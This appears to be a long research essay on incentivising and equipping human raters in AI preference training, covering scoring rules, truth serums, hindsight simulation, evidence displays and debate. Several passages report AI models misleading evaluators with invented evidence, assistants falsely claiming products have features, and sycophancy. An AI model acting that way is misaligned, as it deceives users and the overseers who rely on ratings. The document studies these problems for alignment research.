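Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is $p\ln y+(1-p)\ln(1-y)$. Its slope, $p/y-(1-p)/(1-y)$, is positive when $y$ is below $p$, zero when they are equal and negative when $y$ is above $p$, so she again does best by reporting $p$. This rule penalizes overconfidence much more harshly, since a rater who reports 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. A developer paying raters real money would have to cap how extreme the reports can be.

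Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If raters earned $y$ dollars when the correction was right and $1-y$ dollars when it was wrong, a rater who was 70% sure would expect 58 cents for reporting 70% and 70 cents for claiming certainty.

The proof assumes that raters care only about their average earnings. Many people would give up some expected pay to avoid a bad outcome, and under the Brier rule they can do so by moving their report toward 50%. For example, a rater whose satisfaction grows with the square root of her pay would report about 65% when she believed the probability was 70%. *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman et al., 2009) introduced a way to measure people's attitudes to risk and correct for them. In its experiment on stock prices, the correction made stated probabilities more consistent, though not fully consistent.

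For preference rating, asking for probabilities would help separate raters who know the correction is right from those who are guessing, and would let raters admit doubt. But as *Collective Revelation* points out, scoring rules need an observable outcome. They therefore still require an answer key, although they make better use of it.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes that use other raters' reports when no answer key exists. Simple matching belongs to this family, and its fault is that anyone who suspects they are in the minority has a reason to lie. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a scheme that removes this reason. Raters give their own answer and also predict what percentage of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

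$$\ln\frac{\text{share of raters who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

where the average is a geometric mean. Answers score well if they are more common than the raters collectively predicted, and raters also earn points for predicting accurately.

Suppose 30% of raters give the correct answer and 70% the wrong one. The table shows the scores under two average predictions, ignoring the small difference between kinds of average.

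| Answer | Actual share | Prediction in case 1 | Score | Prediction in case 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 20% | +0.41 | 35% | −0.15 |
| Wrong | 70% | 80% | −0.13 | 65% | +0.07 |

In the first case, the serum rewards an informed minority that simple matching would have punished. In the second case, the same people give the same answers, but it rewards the misinformed majority because raters expected the correct answer to be more common than it was.

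The serum rewards sincerity rather than rewarding truth directly, because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An informed rater might guess that 40% of raters know muscle can't turn into fat, and expect misinformed raters to guess lower, perhaps 20%. The average prediction should then fall somewhere between 20% and 40%, below her own estimate, so she expects the correct answer to be surprisingly common.

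A misinformed rater reasons the same way and expects the wrong answer to be surprisingly common, so both raters expect to score best by saying what they believe. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, compare this to a school test, where two students with different answers can't both be right but each should still write down the one they believe. An honest rater can get a low score, and a mistaken rater can get a high one.

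The serum could therefore lead a rater to stop picking an answer out of kindness when she knows it is false, but it can't reduce self-agreement. Even the first effect requires the developer to ask which answer is accurate, not just which is better.

The mathematical guarantee also depends on other raters being honest and on the group being large enough. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people in which lying scores better than honesty under the serum. There is a 70% chance that 80% of people have had a good experience with something and a 30% chance that only 10% have. In the group of three, someone who has had a good experience expects a score of −0.45 for saying so and +0.30 for lying. In a very large group, the same person expects +0.19 for honesty and −0.24 for lying.

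Developers often collect only a few verdicts on each pair of answers, and Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment used five. Witkowski and Parkes offer a version that works for any group of at least three raters when only two verdicts are possible. It takes another rater's prediction, moves it up or down depending on the rater's own verdict, and uses the Brier rule to score the result against a third rater's verdict. In the three-person example, a rater earns an expected 0.79 from this part of the score by being honest and 0.66 by lying. No rater's total payment can be negative.

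A related scheme, the peer truth serum, keeps simple matching but pays more for matching on a rare answer. Its basic form divides the payment by the answer's known share of past answers. With the misconception at 70%, an informed rater has a 30% chance of a match worth $3.33 if she tells the truth, and a 70% chance of a match worth $1.43 if she conforms. Either choice earns her $1 on average, so she no longer gains by conforming. If she also thinks the next rater is a little more likely to know the truth than the past figures suggest, honesty pays better. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports experiments in which this bonus corrected biases that adding more workers could not, and raised accuracy by up to 80%, though the typical gain was presumably smaller.

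### Experiments with the serum

The clearest evidence that the serum changes behaviour comes from a test of whether people are honest about what they know. Weaver and Prelec gave 133 people a list of 72 names and terms from fields such as philosophy and the life sciences and asked which they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognise them was lying, careless or confused. In one group, the third of participants with the best serum scores earned $25 each. In the other, the researchers asked everyone to be honest and paid $25 each to a random third. Some people in each group could also earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

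Without the serum, the 10 cents led people to claim more items, real and invented. People under the serum claimed fewer invented items than the comparison group, even when they were also offered the 10 cents, and recognised about as many real ones. They also took nearly a minute longer over the questionnaire. In later experiments, the serum did better than a solemn oath to tell the truth. It even reduced false claims over the course of a survey when participants were paid without any explanation of the formula.

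This experiment is relevant to raters because they, like its participants, may have a reason to give an answer they don't believe. But people usually know whether they recognise a name, at least if they stop to think, while raters who share a user's misconception don't already know the right answer.

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, tested 14 social and financial schemes on online workers who had to analyse the content of a text, a task closer to the work of a paid annotator. Most schemes had weak effects. The two that clearly improved accuracy were the Bayesian truth serum and a financial penalty for disagreeing with other workers. Both combined money with a prompt to think about how others would answer.

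The penalty for disagreement worked even though it pays for conformity. The workers did better than chance overall, so the answer a colleague was likely to give was often correct. Workers who could not confer also had to read the material to guess what others would say. The same penalty would push informed raters toward the wrong answer on a question where a misconception is popular. Because both schemes worked, it is also unclear whether the serum's formula mattered or whether thinking about other people's answers was enough.

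Pay did not make up for every difference between workers. Shaw and colleagues found that workers in India did significantly worse than those in the United States under every incentive scheme, and that results varied a lot with the difficulty of the question. There may also be less room for improvement now. *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies*, a later study of annotation on Mechanical Turk, found that some methods still improved quality, but its unassisted workers were more accurate than workers a few years earlier.

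In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to separate the serum's effect from the effects of its components. Their study was a registered report, meaning a journal or review body accepted the plan before data collection. They asked 706 people in the UK how far they agreed with seven statements on subjects such as torture, free will and the nature of truth. One group received ordinary pay, another could earn a bonus for vaguely described "quality", a third predicted other people's answers without a bonus, and a fourth answered under the serum.

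The serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the ordinary group's on any of the seven statements, although one difference came extremely close to the threshold. An earlier study by Schoenegger had found differences on four of the same statements. A few differences appeared between the other groups, and some suggested that making predictions changes people's answers. This evidence is weak because the test treated one group's answers as an exact standard and ignored their chance variation. Under a test that allowed for this variation, no two groups differed significantly.

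This failure is limited evidence against the serum, because people had no obvious reason to lie about free will on an anonymous survey and there may have been little dishonesty to remove. The study also had no correct answers to check against, so it could detect whether people's answers changed but not whether they improved. Schoenegger and Verheyen reserve judgment on whether researchers should use the serum. Together, the experiments suggest that the serum helps when people are careless or tempted to say something they don't believe, and that it may do little otherwise.

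None of these experiments used pairs of AI answers. Lehmann's (2024) review of these payment schemes suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. A developer might also consider this before paying raters through a formula that few of them will understand.

### A pay model for preference annotators

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study preference rating directly in *How Humans Help LLMs*, using a mathematical model and public preference data but no experiment on pay. They assume that an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Careful annotators may still disagree, because the model allows for differences in taste and has no correct answers. The developer can't see $\eta$, so has to estimate it.

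One way to check annotators is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs, but this works poorly when the choice is close. If careful annotators and experts each choose the more popular answer only 60% of the time, a careful annotator agrees with the expert on 52% of pairs, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs agrees on 51.6%. Telling these two annotators apart would take roughly 100,000 checks. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed between 100 and 500 checks per annotator to become reasonably reliable.

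Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice and check whether they give the same verdict. If careful people contradict themselves 1% of the time, the perfectly careful annotator is consistent on 99% of the repeated pairs and the other on about 89%. Around 40 repeats would usually be enough to tell them apart.

Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of using these checks to set pay: a fixed bonus for passing a test, and pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. They measure how much worse off each leaves the developer than if it could see the annotator's effort directly. With four times as many checks, this gap shrinks to about a quarter of its size under steadily rising pay but only to about half under the bonus. No other kind of contract improves at a faster rate than rising pay. This supports Ipeirotis's advice against pass marks, but for a different reason,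 since the model is about annotators who dislike having their pay depend on luck.

This payment scheme assumes that bad ratings are random, which isn't true of agreement bias. A rater who always picks the agreeing answer would earn the full amount, just as she would pass the consistency filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tested. A rater who learns between the two showings that muscle can't turn into fat, and changes her verdict, will lose money.

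Expert checks can go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose only 30% of careful raters pick the correction in a mixed pair, while experts pick it 95% of the time. Careful raters then agree with the experts 32% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. On such pairs, a bonus for matching the expert would pay more for guessing than for careful rating. Random ratings would even be better for training than the careful ones, since they favour neither answer, but ratings from informed raters would be much better. Liu and colleagues consider it unlikely that annotators and experts would disagree on most pairs. That is reasonable for a whole dataset, but mixed pairs about popular misconceptions are an exception.

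The model is therefore useful for catching carelessness, and a developer could combine it with gold questions to catch shared mistakes.

### Community Notes

On Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A note appears to the public only if it gets enough support from people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings. Raters gain standing when their rating matches the note's eventual verdict and lose it when the two conflict, and new volunteers need enough standing before they can write notes. Permission to write notes therefore rewards agreement much as a payment would.

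Suppose 80 raters belong to one political camp and 20 to another. One note is rated helpful by 90% of the first camp but only 10% of the second, while another gets 70% support in both. In a simple vote, the first note wins by 74% to 70%. If each camp counts equally, the first note's support falls to 50% and the second wins. The real system infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings instead of asking for their politics, then estimates how much of a note's support remains after accounting for shared viewpoints.

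Requiring support from both sides weakens people's incentive to favor their own, because neither side can decide the verdict alone. In AI ratings, this could reduce raters' preference for answers that match their own views on politically divisive questions. If a user repeats a false claim that flatters one party, raters from that party may prefer the answer that agrees, but that answer would also need support from the other side.

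But agreement bias often doesn't depend on which camp a rater belongs to. People of all political views may wrongly believe that muscle turns into fat, and a wish to be kind to the user may be just as widespread. An answer that appeals to that belief and that wish would appear to have broad support. A developer could compare other groups, such as people with and without medical training, but would need to know which division matters for each question.

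The rule for earning standing also gives raters nothing for supporting a true note that never gets a favourable verdict, which may happen when one camp rejects it. Raters who want to build standing do better by supporting notes that everyone will accept. In AI training, this could produce raters who are good at recognising uncontroversial corrections but reluctant to support unpopular ones. Requiring agreement between opponents makes conformity harder to exploit, but raters still earn credit by predicting what others will approve.

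### Which ratings have an answer to check?

The choice of payment depends on what a developer can use as a key.

| What the rater judges | Available key | Suitable payment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether muscle turns into fat | Settled knowledge | Gold questions, with votes or probabilities |
| Whether a piece of code works | A test | Gold questions or a scoring rule |
| Which side is right in an open scientific dispute | None yet | The truth serum, for sincerity only |
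| Who behaved badly in a quarrel with a flatmate | None | The truth serum, for sincerity only |
| Which reply sounds kinder | The rater's own reaction | Flat pay |

Payment for being right is therefore practical mainly in the first two rows. Gold questions about facts make raters more careful on other items only if raters can't tell which items have a key. Raters can easily guess that a question about muscle might have one and that the flatmates' quarrel probably doesn't, so they could be strict about facts and lenient about the quarrel without losing any pay.

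Some parts of a personal conversation can be checked. If a user describes a dispute with a flatmate, a reply may misstate what the user wrote, invent a motive for the flatmate, or get tenancy law wrong. A developer could plant such errors in some replies, leave others unchanged, and pay raters equally for finding an error and for correctly reporting that there was none. Raters would then have a reason to read flattering replies closely, even though nobody could pay them for knowing who was right in the dispute.

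## Letting raters see evidence and outcomes before they judge

A bonus for finding errors does little to help a rater who can't find them. Suppose Ben, the annotator who wants his verdicts to be true, is comparing two answers about a tenant's deposit. One agrees with the tenant that the landlord has broken the law, and the other explains why the landlord hasn't. Both cite a statute. Ben has never studied housing law and has three minutes, so he will probably pick whichever answer reads better. Like the survey respondents who sincerely believed an error, he lacks information that a bonus can't provide.

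A developer could show him evidence about whether each answer is true, or show him what happened to a tenant who followed it.

### Paid to be right and still misled

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) put paid evaluators in roughly Ben's position. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own tests.

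The team compared verdicts on each model's output before and after reinforcement learning. An evaluator "approves" an output by judging it correct.

| Task, and the reward used in training | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward fitted to human verdicts on the same kind of task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
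| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models at either task, but evaluators approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the evaluators' accuracy ended up below chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their programs were harder to read, and even the faulty ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

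The programming bonus was flawed because it rewarded confident guessing more than admitting doubt. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with no idea could therefore expect an average of $5 by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues discouraged "unsure" on purpose, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a true probability.

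*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the training half of the study. They found that the study's code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482, so in most cases the model lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. When they reran one of the two reading setups with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, the reward and the true accuracy rose together.

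They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other setups. They would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in the programming task, where the code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues reply that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate judges without time to check a long source.

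The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but it is better evidence about raters, because they made their mistakes regardless of what had shaped the arguments they read. Even before the model was trained, people who were paid for accuracy and could see the source got about four in ten verdicts wrong on the reading task. The study had no unpaid or untimed group, so it can't show how much the bonus or the time limit mattered.

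### Rating a forecast or an outcome

Advice is useful mainly for what happens after someone takes it. A person who rates it immediately has to predict that, and the advice itself influences the prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, build a training method around this problem. They distinguish two values that a rating might express:

$$\text{foresight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\,[U(s,z)] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight value} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\,[U(s,z)]$$

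$s$ is the state of the world, $z$ is the person's state of mind after reading the answer, and $U$ is the benefit she can expect given both. The foresight value averages $U$ over her own beliefs, $b(z)$, which the answer helped to form. The hindsight value averages $U$ over the probabilities given by a simulator, $P_W$, that has no access to the answer. Her state of mind still matters to the hindsight value because the answer affects what she does next, but her beliefs no longer affect the estimate of how well things will go.

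In the paper's main example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. The assistant can see a table of features that she can't. Option A has 8K and costs $1,860, option B costs $1,010 with no resolution listed, and option C has 8K and costs $1,438. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told her that B had 8K, so she bought it. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

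If she rates the two assistants right after the conversation, the first seems to have saved her $428, but if she waits until B arrives without 8K, she will prefer the second. Liang and colleagues score her result as −1 if she buys something that lacks the feature and 0 if she buys nothing. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. C scores 1, A scores 0.77 and B scores −1.

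In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the rating comes only after a simulator has played out the purchase and its result. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives separate evidence that preferences depend on forecasts. In its experiments, changing what people believed an AI agent could do changed their preferences about its behaviour.

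### What the theorem assumes

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as raters see further ahead. Suppose benefits arrive in steps, each worth between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar r$, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. A rater compares two histories after seeing $N$ steps of what followed. The probability that she prefers the first lies within

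$$\sigma\!\left(c\left[\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry formula, $\Delta R$ is the true difference in long-run benefit, and $c$ measures how reliably her choices follow the benefits. The term after ± is the most that the unseen future could add or subtract. It shrinks as $N$ grows.

The theorem assumes that the rater judges what she sees by her real interests, with only random mistakes. A rater who wants to feel vindicated violates that assumption, because her errors all favor the view she already holds. The theorem also sets no limit on the damage a false simulated history can do.

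### The shopping experiments

To test the method, Liang and colleagues trained small open models as shopping assistants and as advisers on restaurants and courses. A larger AI model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the preferences used in training. In the shopping task, a model trained on immediate ratings earned an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true benefit averaged −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the benefit to +0.18. Satisfaction and benefit also conflicted in the other two settings, and hindsight ratings again improved the benefit.

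The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of two trained assistants. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| Training feedback | Rating at once (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | True benefit | Regretted the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
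| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | +0.43 | 23% |

Raters at first gave nearly the same ratings to an assistant that usually left people worse off and one that usually helped them. Learning a single fact about the purchase then lowered their rating of the worse assistant by more than a point. This is the most direct evidence here from human raters that learning an outcome changes ratings in the right direction.

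But the feedback that trained these assistants came from an AI judge rather than from people. In a separate check, the judge's preference matched the human majority in all ten scenarios, which is reassuring for shopping, though ten is a small number. The shoppers also had no mistaken belief to defend. The assistant encouraged their hope of a bargain, and few people would take pride in being right about whether a television has 8K.

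Liang and colleagues tested the shop-trained models for sycophancy by measuring how far their answers shifted when the user's stated preference changed. The untrained model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight model 0.667. These differences are in the right direction but small.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator need not be very accurate, because the assistant can't improve its rating by misleading a simulator that has not read the answer. They tested this by using the same 7-billion-parameter model as both assistant and simulator. Customers' benefit averaged +0.12, compared with +0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

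This was an easy case, because the outcome depended only on whether a product had a particular feature. A simulator can do much worse when it shares a misconception with the assistant. If raters judge only by the simulated outcome and the simulator favours the correction in a share $q$ of mixed pairs, the agreeing answer wins the other $1-q$. If the simulator makes scattered mistakes and $q$ is 70%, training still reduces sycophancy. If it shares the user's misconception, $q$ may be 20%, and running it more often won't help, just as hiring more raters doesn't remove an error they share. The agreeing answer already wins most pairs with such a simulator, so the assistant has no incentive to deceive it.

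Even an accurate simulation can support a false belief. For example, a simulated patient who thinks antibiotics cure colds takes them and feels better within a week. The rater sees a happy patient and approves the advice to take them, although the cold would have ended anyway. To expose the error, the simulator would also have to show the same patient recovering without the drug.

Some harm also takes a long time to appear. In the theorem, the unseen share of the largest possible difference is $\gamma^{N+1}$. If each step is a day and each day counts 1% less than the last, a month of hindsight leaves 73% of that difference unseen, and a year leaves 2.5%. A person wrongly told they can skip their blood-pressure tablets may feel fine for far longer than a month. Real outcomes like this arrive too late for most training schedules. A simulator can cover ten years in seconds, but small errors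 build up. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, multi-stage situations will need simulations that adapt to the context.

The researchers also show a failure that hindsight encouraged. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant told her that only the $950 model did. She bought it and had no complaints because the racks were adjustable, although her purchase scored 0.81 instead of 1 on the researchers' formula. The outcome of her purchase could not reveal that a cheaper model also had adjustable racks. Raters would need to see the alternatives too, which the researchers call oracle hindsight.

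For the quarrel with a flatmate, a simulator could show the user refusing to apologise and the flatmate moving out. It could just as easily show the flatmate admitting fault, especially if it was built from a sycophantic model. No table of features is enough to determine which outcome is more realistic.

### Showing sources or showing a verdict

Many questions about an answer can be settled by checking a source, without a forecast. Developers can show raters the source or have an AI read it and report a verdict. Recent experiments suggest this choice matters a great deal.

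In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, mostly Google DeepMind researchers, asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Groups of about 72 workers saw different parts of its output.

On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right about 60% of the time, while unaided workers were right 69% of the time. Search results with quotations raised the workers' accuracy to 73%. Displays that added reasoning, verdicts or confidence scores brought no significant overall improvement.

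The reason is that the effect of each kind of help depended on whether the checker was right. When it was right, quotations raised workers' accuracy from 71% to 79%, and reasoning plus a verdict raised it to 86%. When it was wrong, quotations did no measurable harm (64%, compared with 61.5% unaided), but reasoning plus a verdict made workers significantly less accurate. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. With a checker that is right 60% of the time, a drop of about 22 points on the sentences it gets wrong cancels a 15-point gain on the rest.

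*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's national science agency, found a similar problem with explanations. The researchers gave 162 people AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Beside each answer, one group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI explanation. The last two columns of the table below follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates the researchers report.

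| Display | Seconds per correct verdict | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 26% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | 19% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 60% | 98% |

People who read the explanations accepted most of the wrong answers. They also trusted the AI behind the answers more, although they trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted the article or paragraphs. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy might miss this problem and choose the explanations because they were faster.

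The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI explanations because Irons and colleagues told the explaining model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. An honest checker would have done less damage. The result is a better guide to what happens when an assistant defends its own answer, as it does whenever raters see a flattering reply that comes with reasons.

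However, people who saw the paragraphs rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people with the full article, perhaps because they distrusted anything the paragraphs did not confirm. This resembles the overcorrection that followed the accuracy appeal in the political survey. Full articles also seemed to work best for answers that summarised several parts of the text.

Evidence helps raters only if the assistant they are judging does not control it. Wen and colleagues' trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selected fragments of the passage, which look like evidence to a hurried reader. Jain and colleagues' system guaranteed that every quotation came word for word from a web page, and Irons and colleagues used an ordinary search method to pick paragraphs from the article. Liang and colleagues withhold the conversation from their simulator for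 the same reason.

The benefits may also fade with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences, and workers did significantly worse with the full display, including verdict and confidence, than with no help. A developer would need to retest a display as its raters improve.

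### Critics and debaters

An AI critic points out flaws in an answer instead of only giving a verdict. For the tenant's question, it might note that the cited section covers commercial leases. Ben could then check one sentence of the statute instead of learning housing law. Jain and colleagues summarise earlier work on CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. Critics that report more problems also tend to invent more, so a rater should see criticism of both answers. Otherwise one answer could look worse only because it was the one criticised.

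A weaker form of help is to show people the AI's most likely answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. As in the headline experiments, the help made people better at recognising something true, but it did not clearly improve their ability to reject something false.

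In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers so that each can expose the other's mistakes, and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with judges recruited for their mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, and scored their verdicts against the facts. The verdicts were more accurate with debate than with a single AI consultant arguing for one side.

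This experiment is unusually relevant to agreement bias because it recorded the judges' prior beliefs. When the consultant agreed with them, their accuracy barely changed, from 60.0% to 61.3%. When it disagreed, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, and among judges with mainstream views it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. A lone dissenting AI talked many well-informed people out of correct beliefs. Welcoming challenges therefore doesn't necessarily protect raters from error, and a system that always showed them an objection could make their verdicts worse.

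Debate helped judges with mainstream views most. It made sceptical judges less overconfident but improved their accuracy less, even though they had more beliefs that needed correcting.

Jain and colleagues tried a short form of debate in which workers saw one complete argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This avoided over-reliance, but workers did no better than without help, even when the fact-checker's own verdict was right. They may have ignored both arguments. The debaters also could not answer each other, which is much of the point of a debate. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a text the judge hasn't read.

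Debaters may also win by style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment, planned for 400 people, on whether judges favor the side that uses jargon, length, anchoring or unnoticed fallacies. The experiment does not test whether judges favor the side they already agree with. That bias could also affect the result, because a debater defending a user's misconception starts with an advantage if the judge shares it.

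### When the rater already knows

Evidence, critics and debate mainly give raters knowledge they lack. In the first section's invented pool, 40% of raters shared the user's mistake. If evidence convinces half of them, and they then behave like the informed raters, the agreeing answer's share falls from 60% to 50%. If it convinces more than half, the share falls below 50% and training reduces sycophancy. In the other pool, most raters already knew the truth and sided with the user out of kindness, so evidence would not change their ratings.

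Of the aids discussed here, only seeing outcomes could change raters' motives as well as their knowledge, at least when they judge on someone else's behalf. A kind rater who sees the tenant lose in court may realise that siding with him did him no favour. People rating advice about their own lives can still explain a bad result away. A user who lost a friend after refusing to apologise may decide that the friend was unreasonable all along, and go on approving of the assistant that said so. Showing people their own work before and after a correction is another way to make the benefit of the correction visible.

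Few experiments have combined these aids with stronger motives. Wen and colleagues paid for accuracy and supplied the source, but varied neither. Jain and colleagues varied the display but not the reward. Irons and colleagues paid everyone a flat rate, and note that professional data curators might care more about errors and rely less on AI explanations. The shoppers saw outcomes but received no bonus for accurate ratings. None of these experiments used mixed pairs in which a user states a mistaken belief.

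Combining an accuracy bonus with a fact-checker's verdict could also backfire. Across all the sentences in Jain and colleagues' study, the fact-checker was right 88% of the time and an unaided worker 75%, so a worker rewarded for accuracy will usually do best by copying the verdict. The ratings would then be more accurate on average, but they would only repeat the checker's verdicts, including any agreement bias in them.

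## Showing a correction as an improvement

A correction tells a person that something they believed or made is wrong, and what would be right. Raters usually read the unwelcome part first, and many vote before they have taken in the useful part. A developer could present the same correction so that raters see how much it helps the user before they vote.

Developers can present an assistant's correction as an improvement on the screen where a rater judges it, to get a fairer vote. They can also frame the message a rater gets after misjudging a pair of answers this way, to improve the rater's later judgments. Most of the psychological research measures how much people learn from being corrected, which is useful for training raters but provides little evidence about how people rate the correction itself.

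### Loss against a belief, gain against the facts

Priya runs a clothes shop. She has cut the price of an £80 jacket by 25%, to £60, for a sale, and she plans to add 25% afterwards to bring it back to £80. She asks an assistant to check the plan. Adding 25% to £60 gives only £75, so she needs to add a third.

How the correction feels to her depends on what she compares it with. Let $V_b$ be the price she believed her plan would produce, $V_0$ the price it would really have produced, $V_1$ the price under the corrected plan, and $s$ the sting of having been wrong, measured in pounds:

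$$\text{against her belief: } V_1 - V_b - s = 80 - 80 - s = -s$$

$$\text{against the facts: } V_1 - V_0 - s = 80 - 75 - s = 5 - s$$

The corrected plan gains her £5 a jacket compared with what would have happened, but nothing compared with what she thought she already had, and the second comparison makes her feel foolish. A before-and-after display encourages the first comparison. It doesn't change $s$, so it won't persuade someone who minds being wrong more than losing the money.

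Being corrected hurts partly for social reasons. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) summarises politeness theory, in which "face" means the positive self-image that people try to maintain around others. Contradicting someone threatens their face, so speakers in many cultures hedge their disagreement or leave it out, even with robots. A rater who sides with a mistaken user out of kindness is avoiding disagreement in much the same way.

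The display helps less when the truth is worse than what the person believed. Suppose Priya asks whether she can afford a second shop, and the correct answer is no. The assistant could show her the money she will avoid losing, but she never expected to lose it, and she still has to give up her hope of a second shop.

### The same correction on two screens

On an ordinary chat screen, Priya reads that her plan won't work and sees thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. She probably hasn't redone the sum. If she presses thumbs-down, she may mean that the correction was false, that it was curt, or that she didn't want to hear it, and the developer can't tell which from the vote. If the assistant had told her the plan was fine, she could have pressed thumbs-up without learning that the jacket would cost £75.

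On the other screen, she sees this before she can vote:

| | Your plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | £60 | £60 |
| Increase after the sale | 25% | 33⅓% |
| New price | £75 | £80 |
| Difference from your £80 target | −£5 | £0 |

She chose the £80 target herself and can check the sums on a calculator, so she doesn't have to take the assistant's word for anything.

The table could also help a paid annotator, who has no pride at stake. An annotator who thought the 25% plan would work can see that it misses the target. One who knew better but wanted to be nice to Priya can see that this would cost her £5 a jacket.

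Like other evidence, the table will have little effect on raters who already know the truth unless it also changes what they consider kind.

Both answers need the same display, because raters may reward a neat table if only the correction has one. A separate calculator should work out what follows from each answer, so that the agreeing answer appears beside its result of £75.

### What people learn from "incorrect"

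*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from earlier research. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain the difference. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback becomes less effective as it draws people's attention away from the task and toward themselves, and their further analyses supported this.

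Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach later devised a task in which people guess which of two symbols in an invented script represents an animal, then learn whether they were right. Because there are only two symbols, being wrong is just as informative as being right. After a short distraction, people answer the reverse question by picking which of the same two symbols represents a non-living object. Those who were told they had guessed right did better on this test than those told they had guessed wrong, by 0.51 to 0.72 standard deviations.

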